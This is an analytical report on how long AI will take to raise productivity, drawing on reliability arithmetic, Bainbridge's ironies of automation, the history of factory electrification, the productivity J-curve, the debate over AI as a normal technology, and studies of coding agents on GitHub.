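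Butler and Finelli also predicted that, without a major change in how engineers designed and checked life-critical systems, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Airliners have since come to rely on far more software, and their accident rate has fallen. Engineers did improve some of their methods, so the forecast may not strictly have failed. Still, being unable to prove a system safe doesn't show that it is dangerous.

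### Long chains of steps

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the result. If a machine gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

| Success rate for each step | All of 10 steps | All of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A demonstration can be misleading about whether a machine is ready for everyday use. A machine that completes a job 60% of the time has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, and one success is enough for a demonstration video. A customer who needs the job done every day would still have to keep someone to handle the other 40%.

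Waymo's cars, for example, stop for remote help about four times per 100 rides. If each stop falls on a different ride, 96% of rides need no help, but a car completes ten rides in a row without help only about two-thirds of the time.

The table is too pessimistic for work in which someone can spot and fix errors. If a checker fixes four-fifths of the mistakes, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 99%. Errors also tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding may ruin several steps in one attempt and leave other attempts unaffected.

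Long chains of steps also make progress look sudden. If the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, a fifty-step job goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. A machine may therefore seem useless for years and then quickly become useful, so a long delay so far is weak evidence that the delay will continue.

### What automation leaves to people

Until a machine can do the whole job, people have to do the rest. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the remaining work is harder than it sounds. She studied industrial control rooms and also drew examples from aircraft cockpits.

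Bainbridge wrote that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over if something goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of watching. The operator is also most likely to have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires unusual skill.

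The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching is no easier, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't judge whether its decisions are right.

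Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

For forecasts, this means the savings from automation arrive late. A firm that automates 90% of a job may still have to pay a person, and perhaps pay for more training than before. Most of the saving comes only when the machine can handle the last and hardest cases. Bainbridge's paper explains this delay better than it predicts its length, because she didn't measure how long it lasts and her evidence came mostly from laboratory studies and plant operators. Later accidents in highly automated cockpits fitted her account closely.

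She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen in offices if AI takes over the simple work that beginners learn from.

### Rebuilding the factory

A machine can be safe, reliable and well staffed and still bring little benefit until its owner reorganises the work. The standard example is the electric motor. David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. According to Devine (1983), their share was about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

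In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive. This saved little, because the building and the work stayed the same. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, let owners remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and place machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

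*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links this change to a sudden rise in productivity. For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Owners had waited mainly because it didn't pay to scrap factories that still worked. David and Wright also point to much cheaper electricity after about 1914 and good conditions for investment in the 1920s. They add that the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise real industrial wages by 50–70% within a decade, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. Much of the gain required reorganisation, but we can't tell from the evidence how long reorganisation would have taken if power had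 been cheap and labour expensive in 1899.

Some of the delay may exist only in the statistics. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) offer an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it spends heavily on training and new ways of working. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the result as an asset, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later.

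Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work for a year, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10% because the redesign, though valuable, isn't counted as output. The next year all 100 workers use the new design and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% in that year, but the firm makes only 15% more than it did at the start, and the redesign took a tenth of its labor for a year.

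Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing assets by comparing firms' stock market value with the assets on their books. In the version published in 2021, they calculated that counting the assets that went with computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. This estimate assumes that investors valued firms correctly, but share prices also rise because of monopoly power or excitement. The idea is also easy to misuse, since anyone whose technology has brought no gain can claim to be at the bottom of the curve.

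### The case for the old pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did. In slides summarising their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slow process in which people adopt a product and then adapt their work to it. A better model speeds up only part of the path from invention to use.

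The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists the need to build products, change how organisations work, and deal with regulation as "speed limits" on the use of AI. These limits come from people and institutions, which don't work faster when a model improves. According to Prospect's summary of the argument, AI will take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

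Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where mistakes can kill. AI systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed in hospital use. They also blame the delays to driverless cars on the many unusual situations on the road. A new model doesn't change the 3/r rule, and a general system may be harder to check than a narrow one because its inputs vary much more.

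*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against predicting social effects from the technology alone. It notes that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened. The warning is sensible, but it also applies to the guide's own forecast that widespread use will take decades.

### The case for a shorter lag

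People who expect faster change can answer that the history of electricity is a poor guide to software. To use electric power, a factory owner in 1899 needed a power station, wiring and eventually a new building. Billions of people already own the devices they need to use a chatbot, and its developer can give them all a better version on the same day.

General systems also take less work to adapt to each task. A hospital has to test and install a separate imaging tool for almost every kind of abnormality, but an office worker can give a language model a new task in a few sentences. If the results are poor, the worker can change the instructions without waiting for a supplier.

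The most important argument that AI will shorten the lag is that it can do some of the integration itself. It can write the code that connects an old system to a new one, convert records, draft procedures and produce training material. With earlier technologies, companies had to wait for scarce engineers and managers to do this kind of work, such as redesigning a factory around electric motors.

If an AI system could use the same screens and messages as an employee, a firm might be able to put it in an existing job without redesigning anything else. But this resembles group drive, in which factory owners attached electric motors to the old shafts. That was the easiest way to adopt electricity, and it brought little of the eventual gain. Firms could adopt AI workers quickly and still take years to learn what to do differently.

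In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes a different objection. She accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. She is right that one doesn't follow from the other, because how fast a technology spreads and how large its effects eventually are are separate questions. Her objection doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed.

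### What the figures show so far

The number of users is consistent with the view that AI shortens the lag. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people worldwide, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. But someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who uses AI all day, so the figure shows how fast people tried the technology but little about how it changed their work.

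Firms have moved more slowly. About 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, half of firms would be using it by early 2031. That would be faster than electrification, but the comparison exaggerates AI's lead because a firm can answer yes after buying one subscription. The survey figure may also understate use, since staff often use AI on their own and a small bakery counts as much as a large bank.

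Programming is a better test because researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared their output before and after adoption. By the time developers had adopted autonomous agents, which can do long coding tasks on their own, their output had changed as follows.

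| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code ("commits") | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |

Earlier tools had also raised coding activity. Software that completes a programmer's lines raised it by 40%, and adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't increase.

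Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps that remain, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of the standard formula shows how restrictive this is:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1, and the exponents follow from the elasticity. The equal weights are this report's assumption, for illustration. If A rises by 180% while H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%, so more code alone would add almost nothing further. Releases could grow much more only if people also did more or if AI took over the human steps, as expected under the faster view.

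The gap has other possible causes. Commits are a crude measure of work, and an agent might save its changes more often than a person does. But *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with agents were larger than those made by people alone, so more frequent saving is probably not the main cause. Some of the new projects may also be unfinished. The lack of extra app use doesn't prove that the new apps are worthless, because people may spend the same few minutes a day on a better app instead of an older one.

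An earlier estimate was much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, a small and shrinking lead over other countries. The summary of their dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, released in January 2026, gives the resulting increase in code contributions as only 3.6%. The two studies are compatible because Daniotti and colleagues included people who didn't use AI in their average and first reported their results before autonomous agents were common. Still, the gap between 29% and 3.6% is a reason not to treat the share of work that AI does as the amount of extra work that gets done.

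These figures suggest that AI has shortened the lag before people try it much more than the lag before they produce more with it. A 30% rise in releases within a few years is large by historical standards. But AI should shorten the lag more easily in software than in most fields, because programmers can test code with little effort, most code needs no regulator's approval, and many of the people building AI are programmers.

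### What would decide between them

Both sides expect more users, so a rise in users wouldn't settle the dispute. They disagree about what happens after adoption, and the observations below would help show which side's forecast is right. The dates and thresholds are judgements.

| What to watch | Evidence for a shorter lag | Evidence for the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases and use among developers who adopt AI | By 2028, both grow nearly as fast as coding activity | Coding activity keeps rising, but releases stay about 30% higher |
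| Human hours spent reviewing and testing each release | They fall sharply, with no more faults than before | They stay the same or rise |
| Share of working hours in which people use AI | Well above the 18% that the LEAP experts expect by 2030 | Most firms say they use AI, but the share stays near today's level |
| Time needed to install the same system in another hospital or city | It falls quickly with each new site | Each site takes about as long as the last |
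| Permission for AI to work unchecked on a task such as reading mammograms | Regulators grant it within about five years of a successful trial | A person still checks every case after ten years |

The first two rows can be tested soonest, because new figures on software could appear every few months. If releases stay near 30% while AI keeps improving at code, it will be hard to argue that AI is doing the integration itself. If releases catch up, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about offices but could still be right about hospitals, where a programmer's habit of releasing something and fixing it later can injure patients.
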